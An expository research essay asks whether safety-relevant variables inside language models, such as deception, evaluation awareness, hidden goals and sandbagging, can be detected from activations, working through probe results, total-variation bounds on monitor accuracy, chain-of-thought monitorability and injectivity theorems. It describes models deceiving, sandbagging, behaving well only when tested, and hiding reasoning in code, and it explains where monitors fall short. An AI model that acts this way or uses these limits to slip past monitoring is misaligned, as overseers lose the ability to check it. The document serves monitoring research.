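# Whether safety-relevant variables inside AI models are detectable in principle, or only with better probes

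## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models compute a great deal that never appears in the text they write. Some of it matters for safety, such as whether a model takes its own answer to be false. Probing methods try to recover such facts from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Probes often fail, and a failure is hard to interpret because the fact may be undetectable by any method or only by the one that was tried. The question of which is true became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, was harder to monitor than the previous model's. The overview also stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

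Suppose a developer uses a probe to monitor one of Google's open Gemma 3 models for deception, then moves to the largest model in the family, which has 27 billion parameters. A new probe built the same way separates honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in a clean test, but does no better than chance when the model is told to answer like a pirate or a robot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measured this drop. Across eight such styles, the probe averaged 0.485 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, while a probe built the same way on the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.759. The developer has to decide whether to build a better probe or stop expecting one to work.

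Kumar then trained probes on answers in four of the styles and tested them on the other four, where the average rose to 0.983. This seems to favour building better probes, but some of the gain may come from reading a different layer of the network. At that layer, a plain probe that had seen no styles in training averaged 0.921 on the same four. The probes may also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie, and the probe separated these from honest answers as well as it separated real lies.

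### Activations, layers and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to those numbers, so every token has its own vector of activations at every layer. Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed across conversations. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so a conversation of a thousand tokens produces about 333 million activations of this kind. Kumar's probe used 5,376 of them, from one layer at the last token of the answer.

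A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the run from activations. The linear kind multiplies each number in the vector x by a coefficient, sums the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

A high score s counts as evidence of deception. A developer fits w and b by recording activations from runs with known labels, then adjusting both until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kumar asked each of 1,000 factual questions twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to give a deliberately false answer, and kept a fifth of the 2,000 resulting examples for the final test.

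A quicker way to get w is to average the activations in each of the two conditions and subtract one average from the other. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with only 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) repeated the subtraction for six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, then kept the best of the 480 probes for each dataset. The probe in a published result is usually the best one from a search like this.

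Probes are appealing partly because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which computes its activations anyway. Google has put probes into its Gemini service to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also reports that existing probe designs did badly on long inputs after training on short ones.

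### How to score a probe

A developer turns a probe's score into an alarm by picking a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that set off the alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive runs that set off the alarm and the share of honest runs that don't. Plain accuracy can mislead when most runs are honest. If 99 runs in 100 are honest, a probe that never sets off the alarm has a plain accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

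AUROC, the scale in Kumar's results, needs no threshold. Draw one deceptive run and one honest run at random, with scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

so 1 means that every deceptive run outscores every honest one. A value far below 0.5 is still informative. One of Kumar's probes scored 0.147 on a kind of deception it had not met in training, and reversing its sign would give 0.853. Even a value of exactly 0.5 leaves some room, because deceptive runs could cluster at both ends of the scale with the honest ones in the middle.

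A high AUROC can accompany a good alarm but does not guarantee one. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an AI agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions planted in its data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the support insufficient, but the result is enough to rule out a guarantee. False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each of ten steps in a harmless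 task has an independent 5% chance of setting off the monitor, the task has a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

### The variables that matter for safety

A latent variable here means a property of the model's processing that its output does not state. Researchers in the work above probe most often for deception, which must be defined before anyone can label it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Their best-equipped probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on other lies of this type. On a second type, in which the model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, probes fell to 0.49 on one model and 0.47 on another. The word "deception" may therefore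 cover several variables.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only when someone is checking. In each of the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, at least 93.9% of outputs showed no sign of this awareness, but a linear probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar signal across 35 open models, with a best AUROC of 0.86. The signal was typically strongest just before the middle of the network. However, test prompts also differ from ordinary ones in topic and wording, and a probe can succeed on those differences alone.

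Examples of the other two variables, hidden goals and sandbagging, are harder to get. A hidden goal is an objective the model pursues without disclosing it. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a hidden goal, while a team that could only query the model did not. Such a goal may also be a disposition, a fact about what the model would do on other inputs, that leaves no trace in the current run. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as answering badly to conceal a dangerous skill.

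### What "in principle" means

Z is the latent variable here, and A is the activations that a monitor observes. "This probe detects Z" means that a particular function f(A) tracks Z better than chance. "Z is detectable in principle" means that some function of A does. One working probe is therefore enough to prove that Z is detectable in principle, but a failed probe only rules out that probe, since Z is undetectable only if every function of A fails. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the same asymmetry for pairs of inputs. If a probe gives different readings on two inputs, the model's internal representations of them must differ, but identical readings don't show that the representations are the same unless the probe preserves all the information it reads.

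Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give an example in which information was present in a model's activations but a probe missed most of it. They trained a linear probe on roleplayed deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on sandbagging, where it scored an AUROC of 0.606. A second linear probe, trained on labelled sandbagging examples, scored 0.869 on the same layer's activations, even though it could use only the 100 directions in which the roleplay data varied most.

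The order of the quantifiers also matters. The claim that every kind of deception has a probe that works is weaker than the claim that one probe works for every kind, and a developer who cannot foresee how a model will deceive needs the stronger claim to be true. In Gemma 3 27B, probes for each of Kumar's three datasets scored about 1.00 on their own dataset but between 0.147 and 0.774 on the other two. A single function might still cover all three, for example by recognising the setting and then applying the right probe.

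Even so, the existence claim has no truth value until someone fixes the view, the computation allowed, and what the observer already knows.

The view is the part of the run that the monitor observes. In Nemotron 49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the last token's activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the earliest layers, but did no better than about chance after that. An average over all the tokens still separated them in the middle layers. Goyal and colleagues tested small classifiers in a setup where a dishonest developer replaces the classifier's answer to a query with its answer to some other input, and an auditor tries to notice. When the auditor's view was limited to the reported yes or no, the substitution was undetectable with any amount of data or computing power, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance. A view that included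 the classifier's raw score and hidden layers raised the AUROC and made the substitution partly detectable.

Seeing more of a model does not always give a monitor more information, though. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor of a model's input and chain of thought with the best possible monitor that also sees the activations. The second monitor's advantage is limited by how much relevant information the activations hold beyond the text. Gao points out that this extra information can be zero. A model's inputs and weights determine its activations, so an observer with all the inputs, the weights and unlimited computing power could calculate the activations, and reading them directly would only save computation.

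That is a reason to state how much computation is allowed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that are encrypted. They contain full information about the enemy's plans, which a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could extract, but they are close to worthless to anyone with realistic computing power. The paper's measure of usable information therefore counts only what a specified class of predictors can extract.

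If the codebreaker has the key, the plans are easy to read even though the message and the computing budget are the same, so the question has to include what the observer already knows. For probes, this knowledge comes mostly from labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, note that an observer can extract the full theoretical amount of information only by knowing the true probability distribution, which nobody training a probe knows. With very little data, their learner did worse with the rich activations of the language model BERT than with a simple category code, because it overfitted. In the lie-detection tests of Goyal and colleagues, increasing the number of labelled transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.06 when the probe could see hidden layers and 0.17 when it could not. An auditor looking for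 a goal that nobody suspects may have no labelled examples.

The developer is then asking whether any function of this view can track Z to a stated accuracy over a stated range of situations, if the function must fit within this computing budget and be learnable from this knowledge. Without the limits on computation and knowledge, the answer depends only on the view, and it sets an upper limit on how accurately any monitor using that view can track Z.

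### Four reasons for a score at chance

A probe may fail because the variable is absent, meaning that nothing in the view changes with it. The variable may also be infeasible to extract, because the activations carry it in a form that no practical computation can decode. It may lie outside the probe class, meaning that some practical function recovers it but no probe of the chosen kind, such as a linear one, does. Or the examples may be mislabelled for the purpose, so that the probe has learned another property that correlated with the labels in training.

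The developer with the 27-billion-parameter model would respond differently to each, by looking elsewhere in the run, giving up on reading this variable from activations, trying a more flexible probe, or collecting new examples. Kumar's repair changed both the layer and the training examples. The plain probe's 0.921 suggests that the change of layer accounts for most of the improvement, but Kumar reports no probe trained on varied styles at the original layer, which would have ruled out absence if it had worked.

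## The most that any monitor can detect

Two probability distributions limit how accurate a monitor can be. P₀ is the distribution of the monitor's observations when the latent variable Z is off (for example, when the model answers honestly), and P₁ is their distribution when Z is on. If P₀ and P₁ are identical, no computation on the observations can tell the two cases apart. If they never overlap, a monitor built with full knowledge of both would make no mistakes.

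Most cases fall between these extremes, and the total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose a view has three possible readings, "low", "medium" and "high". Honest runs produce them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and deceptive runs with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of "high" differs by 0.3, and no event's probability differs by more, so TV is 0.3.

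### The bound and its proof

Let F be the set of observations that a monitor flags. Its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½[P₁(F) + 1 − P₀(F)] = ½ + ½[P₁(F) − P₀(F)]

Since F is an event, the difference in the last bracket cannot exceed TV. Therefore

BA ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁)

A monitor reaches this limit by flagging every observation that is more probable under P₁ than under P₀. Each flagged observation adds its probability under P₁ to the bracket and subtracts its probability under P₀, so the best F contains every observation that increases the total and none that reduces it. This rule is the likelihood-ratio test, because it compares the ratio of the two probabilities with 1. In the example, it flags "high" and has a balanced accuracy of 65%. Flagging some observations at random doesn't help, because a randomised monitor's balanced accuracy is an average over non-random monitors and can't exceed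 that of the best one.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves the bound in this form for monitors of AI transcripts, and says plainly that it is the classical Bayes bound for equal priors and equal costs. Nothing in the proof is specific to AI. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same inequality to detectors of machine-written essays, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to software that checks AI agents for failures. Both use the equivalent form

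true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

*Blind to What They Can Fix* adds that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. For a probe on one layer at one token, P₀ and P₁ are distributions over that single vector. A more flexible probe on the same vector has the same bound, while a probe that also reads a second layer may have a higher one.

The same inequality limits AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal, so the area is at most 1 − ½(1 − TV)². If TV is 0.3, AUROC is at most 0.755.

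### One reading and many

Suppose each reading has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in honest runs and 1 in deceptive runs. The likelihood ratio at a reading x is e^(x − ½), which exceeds 1 when x is above ½, so the best threshold is ½, halfway between the averages. A monitor using it catches 69% of deceptive runs and passes 69% of honest ones. TV is 0.38, so no monitor of this one reading can have a balanced accuracy above 69%.

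The monitor can average nine independent readings from the same run. The two means stay 1 apart, but the standard deviation falls to a third, so the separation becomes 3 standard deviations. TV rises to 0.87 and the ceiling to 93%. In general, n independent readings multiply the separation by √n, so a monitor can exceed the ceiling for one reading by taking more independent readings.

Some of this gain disappears if the monitor turns each reading into a yes or no before combining them. A majority vote of nine independent alarms, each with a balanced accuracy of 69%, reaches 89%, compared with 93% when the readings are combined directly. *Aggregation of expert advice, revisited* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the best possible error for such independent votes, including when an alarm's true positive rate differs from its true negative rate.

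Repeated observation helps most when each observation reveals very little. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares two models whose outputs agree except on a small share of inputs, called triggers. The TV from one query is at most that share. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester who sends a single random query has an accuracy ceiling of 50.05%. A thousand independent queries have a 63% chance of including at least one trigger, which raises the ceiling to as much as 82%.

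Tokens in one conversation are not independent, though. Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the noise in one reading partly repeats in the next. If every pair of readings has a correlation of r in both honest and deceptive runs, averaging n of them multiplies the separation by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

When r is 0.5, nine readings raise the ceiling from 69% to only 75%, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 76%. A thousand tokens could then raise it less than three independent readings of the run would.

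Correlation between tokens can also help. Suppose one token's reading shifts by 1 when the model deceives, and a second token's reading doesn't shift but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second reading is useless alone, but subtracting 0.9 times that reading from the first removes most of the shared noise and leaves the whole shift, which raises the ceiling from 69% to 87%. A developer who discards every token where a probe scores at chance could therefore lose information.

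### When positives are rare

Balanced accuracy gives honest and deceptive runs equal weight, however rare deception is. If a model deceives in one run in 1,000, then 100,000 runs contain 100 deceptive ones. The ideal monitor using nine independent readings catches 93 of them, but it also flags about 6,700 honest runs, so only 1.4% of the runs it flags are deceptive.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable and misses more deception. The likelihood-ratio test still gives the best trade, because no other monitor of the same readings catches more at the same false-positive rate. These are its results with three different thresholds:

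| Threshold chosen for | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest balanced accuracy | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| A false-positive rate of 0.1% | 46% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Fewest errors in total | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

The last row uses a version of the bound for unequal base rates, from *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014). This version weights each distribution by how often its case occurs before measuring the difference between them. At best, this monitor makes 86 errors in 100,000 runs, while one that never flags anything makes 100.

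A real probe shows a similar trade-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini. A linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the probe's scores followed two Gaussians with equal spread and the same AUROC, it would catch about 79% and 71%, so it does much worse at strict thresholds than its AUROC suggests. The comparison is rough because the false positives are counted per turn and the catches per transcript. False alarms accumulate over turns, so the false-positive rate per transcript is probably higher than 1% or 2%.

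### Why a monitor falls below its ceiling

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. Let H be the class of monitors available to the developer, and let TV_H be the largest value of P₁(F) − P₀(F) over the sets F that monitors in H can flag. For any monitor M in that class,

1 − BA(M) = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + [½ + ½TV_H − BA(M)]

The first term is irreducible. The second comes from missing knowledge, since a monitor outside H could avoid it, and the third comes from poor use of the signal. The single Gaussian reading has a ceiling of 69%. If the best monitor in the developer's class reaches 65% and the developer's own monitor reaches 60%, then 31 of the 40 missing points are irreducible, 4 come from missing knowledge and 5 come from poor use.

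Measuring these parts requires a case where TV is known, so Xu built one. In it, an assistant serves several customers from one system, and a leak occurs when it gives one customer a value from another's record. Nine language models acted as monitors, reading short transcripts and approving or blocking each one. The transcripts covered 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values.

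For the hardest level, Xu drew two values from a list and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. The transcript shows only one, and the distribution of the value shown is the same whether or not there was a leak, so TV is exactly 0. Xu raised TV to a chosen level by replacing that fraction of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address.

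At a TV of 0, all nine models scored at chance, as the theorem requires. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Several models gave almost the same verdict whatever the transcript contained. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though with only nine models, the test could have detected only a large effect.

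Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. At a TV of 0, it stayed at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after). Most of the shortfall at a TV of 1 therefore arose because the models made poor use of a signal they could recognise once told to look for it. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16 points, and a lack of capability could account for some of them.

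A control experiment tested the effect of missing knowledge alone. The leaked value was always one designated entry from the field's own list. TV was again 1, but only an observer who knew which entry Xu had designated could use the difference. The program scored 50% and the models 49.8%. Xu attributes the whole shortfall to missing knowledge, but that depends on the choice of H. If H includes monitors that can learn the designated value from labelled examples, the same 50 points would count as poor use instead.

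Xu's first attempt shows why an exact construction matters. It used 40 handwritten pairs of values, and two language models certified that the values in each pair were impossible to tell apart using one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so guessing that value could beat chance without considering the field. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

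Xu's monitors read transcripts, not activations. The bound and the three-part split also apply to probes, because the proofs hold for any kind of observation, but the percentages don't carry over. A language model reading a transcript must work out what to look for, whereas a probe learns this from training labels. The strongest monitors in the experiment, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also more than a year old when the paper appeared.

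A probe can still fail to use all of the signal available to it. The two linear probes that Yoo and Skapars tested for sandbagging belong to the same class and read the same layer, so the most they can detect is the same. The gap between their scores comes from poor use of the signal. Xu also gave the monitors a second run of the same request, but that changes what the monitors observe and therefore the most they can detect.

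### Monitors of the chain of thought

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* divides a monitor's errors differently. The monitor has to detect a property Y of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats by hardcoding the answers to known tests. It infers Y from the prompt X and the chain of thought C, before seeing the output O. An ideal monitor assigns the correct probability to each possible output given X and C, and correctly identifies which outputs have Y.

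A practical monitor can go wrong at both steps. The information gap measures its error in predicting the output from the reasoning, and the elicitation error measures its error in judging outputs. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the monitor's probabilities depart from the true ones. If the two errors are G and E, the practical monitor's accuracy is below the ideal monitor's by at most

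√(2(G + E))

If they add up to 0.02, for example, the loss is at most 20 percentage points.

The information gap comes from the monitor's lack of knowledge about how the monitored model gets from reasoning to output, which makes it similar to Xu's missing knowledge. Despite its name, it does not refer to information missing from the chain of thought. If a model reasons in a private code, an outside monitor may have a large information gap, but a monitor that uses the same model to predict the output has none. The elicitation error is closer to poor use of the signal, and includes cases where a misleading rationalisation distracts the monitor. According to the paper, it is likely to be the larger error for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in code.

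The two schemes don't match exactly. Xu's terms add up to the shortfall in balanced accuracy, while G and E only bound a loss of plain accuracy. G and E also leave out the irreducible part, because they measure the distance from the ideal monitor, not from perfect accuracy.

For the ideal monitor, the paper uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It proves that a chain of thought can improve on the prompt alone only if it contains information about the output. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the following identity shows:

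I(O; C | X) = I(Y; C | X) + I(O; C | X, Y)

The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The first term on the right is the part about Y, and the second is the part about everything else in the output. If the left side is zero, both parts are zero and the chain of thought can't help. If it is positive, all of the information may still be in the second part. For instance, the reasoning could reveal which sorting algorithm a program will use but nothing about whether the program cheats.

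An observation can carry information about Y without improving plain accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in one run in 1,000, and a certain phrase in its reasoning raises the probability to one in 100. The best guess is "not cheating" with or without the phrase. But balanced accuracy can improve, because the phrase is more common in runs with cheating, which makes the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of run greater than zero. As long as positives and negatives both occur, an observation has zero mutual information with Y exactly when TV is zero. Positive mutual information therefore puts the ceiling on balanced accuracy above 50%, though possibly only slightly.

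The proof that information about the output is necessary assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, which may not be true of evaluation awareness. A model can write in its reasoning that it is being tested and then give the answer it would have given anyway, so the reasoning reveals the awareness without adding any information about the output. The paper leaves open whether its analysis applies to properties like this.

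### The unknown TV of real activations

Xu could calculate the ceiling because Xu chose the distributions. For real activations nobody knows P₀ or P₁, and a developer has only samples from them. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, turn the bound round to estimate TV from a classifier's results. If a classifier has an error rate of R on balanced data, then

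TV ≥ 1 − 2R

A probe with a balanced accuracy of 90% shows that the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is at least 0.8. A probe at 50% shows only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions, so the best possible monitor could still have a balanced accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The AUROC bound, TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), gives a similar estimate. Kumar's plain probe averaged an AUROC of 0.921 after the change of layer, which implies an average TV of at least 0.60 for the four styles in that test. The ceiling at that layer is therefore at least 80% on average, ignoring sampling error. We can infer almost nothing about the original layer from the original probe's 0.485.

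In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) allow for sampling error by subtracting a margin that depends on the number of test cases. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive runs, a balanced accuracy of 60% supports a TV of at least 0.12 with about 95% confidence. Below about 54%, the same test does not support a TV above 0.

They also show that a standard cutoff can miss a real difference. They drew 10,000 samples from each of two 12-dimensional distributions that were identical except that 1% of the second came from a shifted cluster. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, their classifier flagged 4,879 samples from the first distribution and 4,850 from the second, which is no evidence of a difference. At 0.7, it flagged 13 and 75, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The true TV was just under 0.01, so no monitor of a single sample could achieve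 balanced accuracy much above 50.5%. Even so, the classifier was nearly six times as likely to flag a sample from the second distribution at the higher cutoff.

A developer who wants to show that TV is small needs a classifier that approaches the best possible one as data accumulates. Tao and colleagues prove that a classifier does this for Gaussian distributions if it can use every square and every product of two inputs. For a vector of 5,376 numbers, like those in Gemma 3 27B, that is about 14.5 million features. The guarantee is useful only with many more examples than features, and Kumar had 2,000 examples. The estimate also converges more slowly when the distributions are close together, which is the case a developer with a failed probe would most want to check. Real activations also may not be Gaussian.

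*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes an "Upper-Bound Probe", which it describes as a ceiling on probe performance for a particular dataset. The score is a useful benchmark for other probes, but despite the probe's name, it is only a lower bound on the best performance the activations allow.

A later probe can therefore succeed where earlier ones failed. Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports highly effective probes in the same setting, trained on a more diverse set of falsehoods and reading activations across all layers and tokens. The earlier scores were therefore below the best that any probe could achieve with all of those activations. But the new work changed the activations read, the type of probe and the training data together, so the earlier scores may still have been close to the best possible for the activations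 those probes read.

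## When the activations must contain the variable

A failed probe doesn't show how much the best possible probe could detect, but theory can sometimes establish this without testing any probe. One argument, based on the model's input, is that the activations still hold all the information the input held. Another, based on the output, is that anything that changed the model's behaviour must first have been in the activations.

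### The preservation argument

Suppose no two inputs give a model the same activations. An observer who knows the model could list every possible input beside its activations, find the observed activations in the list, and read off the input. The observer could therefore work out from the activations anything they could work out from the input.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew this conclusion for BERT, which turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Let S be the sentence, T a property such as a word's part of speech, and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing an observation cannot add information about the variable behind it. Here it applies in both directions, because BERT computes the vectors from the sentence and the lookup recovers the sentence from the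 vectors:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities are therefore equal. By the same reasoning, if different inputs always produce different activations, the TV between the activations of honest and deceptive runs equals the TV between their inputs. The best possible monitor of the activations then performs as well as the best possible monitor of the inputs.

The argument assumes that each sentence has a unique vector. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are infinitesimally unlikely to share one. But a trained network's vectors are not random, and some of its steps discard information. Attention, for example, blends the vectors of many tokens into one.

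Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the premise for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. They showed that, with probability one, any two different prompts within the context length produce different vectors for the last token at the final layer. The theorem assumes that the network's components are real-analytic (near every point, each equals a power series), that the initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

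To prove it, fix two prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors when the weights are θ. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set with no volume. Polynomials behave the same way. For instance, θ² − 3θ + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a Gaussian draw has probability zero of equaling either.

Nikolaou and colleagues then construct a setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, by making the last token's vector depend on the token where the prompts first differ. One such setting is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere, so random initial weights almost surely separate the pair. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Finally, they show that a gradient step cannot map a set of weights with positive volume to a set with zero volume, so training does not create collisions.

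A developer could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. The theorem also does not cover rounding.

### Real models and finite precision

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. They counted two prompts as colliding if their vectors were within a millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even when the activations were rounded to 8 bits.

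These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the numbers in a real vector have limited precision. If each of the 5,376 numbers in a Gemma 3 27B vector takes 16 bits, the vector has at most 2^86,016 possible values. The vocabulary has about 2^18 tokens, so there are more prompts of 4,779 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those prompts must produce the same vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this count does not show that any two prompts a person would write produce the same vector.

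*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes a more specific failure, involving a long sequence and a copy of it with the last token repeated. Under certain conditions, the last token's final vectors in the two sequences get closer as the sequences get longer, until the difference is smaller than the machine's precision. The paper reports this collapse in Gemma 7B. A monitor that reads only the last token's final vector then cannot distinguish the sequences, but one that reads every token's vector can, because one sequence has an extra vector. The premise is therefore safest for short prompts and for monitors that read every token's vector.

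Such a view can make the lookup practical. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses the vectors of all tokens at one layer. Each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed vector, then moves to the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

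The last token's vector alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. GPT-2 has about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, too many to try them all. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but computing it efficiently is difficult.

### Why preservation proves so little

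Kumar's honest and deceptive conditions gave the 27-billion-parameter model different instructions, so their prompts differed. If the theorem holds for that model (Nikolaou and colleagues tested the 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions) and rounding causes no collisions, TV is 1 even at the layer where the probe averaged 0.485. The ceiling at that layer would then be 100%, and the probe's failure could not be explained by the variable being absent from the activations.

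However, the same is true of almost any representation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that assigns every sentence its own integer. This representation has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's does. Nikolaou's theorem also holds before training, so a network with random weights preserves its input as well as a trained one. If a prompt asks whether 91 is prime, the untrained network's activations contain the answer in the same sense that the prompt does.

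*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to a model's next-token probabilities. With exact arithmetic, one set of these probabilities would identify a secret system prompt in full, so a monitor would learn nothing more about the prompt by also reading the activations.

Experiments that change the activations have a similar problem if the decoder has no limits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The experimenter passes activations through a reversible map, replaces part of the result with the same part from another run, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that, if every layer preserves the input and a few other conditions hold, then for any network and any algorithm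 that solve the same task, there is a map that makes the network pass the test.

They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. When the map was flexible enough, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues add that their theorem does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

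A decoder this powerful may also recover a fact about the input that the model never processed. If a prompt contains the word "benchmark", a monitor could reconstruct the prompt from the activations, find the word and report that the model has recognised a test, even if the word had no effect on the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". That is true of information in the input, but the developer is asking how the model processed it.

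The guarantee can also be of little practical use. In theory, BERT's vector for a word has at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's vector, which ignores the rest of the sentence. But in Turkish, the best probes that Pimentel and colleagues trained left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such reversals to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

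Finally, the theorem compares different prompts in one model, so it gives no guarantee when Z differs between two runs on the same text, as when an experimenter switches on a behaviour by adding a vector to the activations. For that case, we need an argument that starts from what the model does.

### The causal-use argument

Suppose a variable Z can affect the output Y only through the activations A. The output then can't reveal more about Z than the activations do:

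I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; Y)  and  TV(A) ≥ TV(Y)

TV(A) is the distance between the distributions of A with Z on and with Z off, and TV(Y) is the same distance for the output. The first inequality is the data-processing inequality again. Pimentel and Cotterell state it for a function of an observation, but it also holds when the processing includes random sampling, if the randomness is independent of Z.

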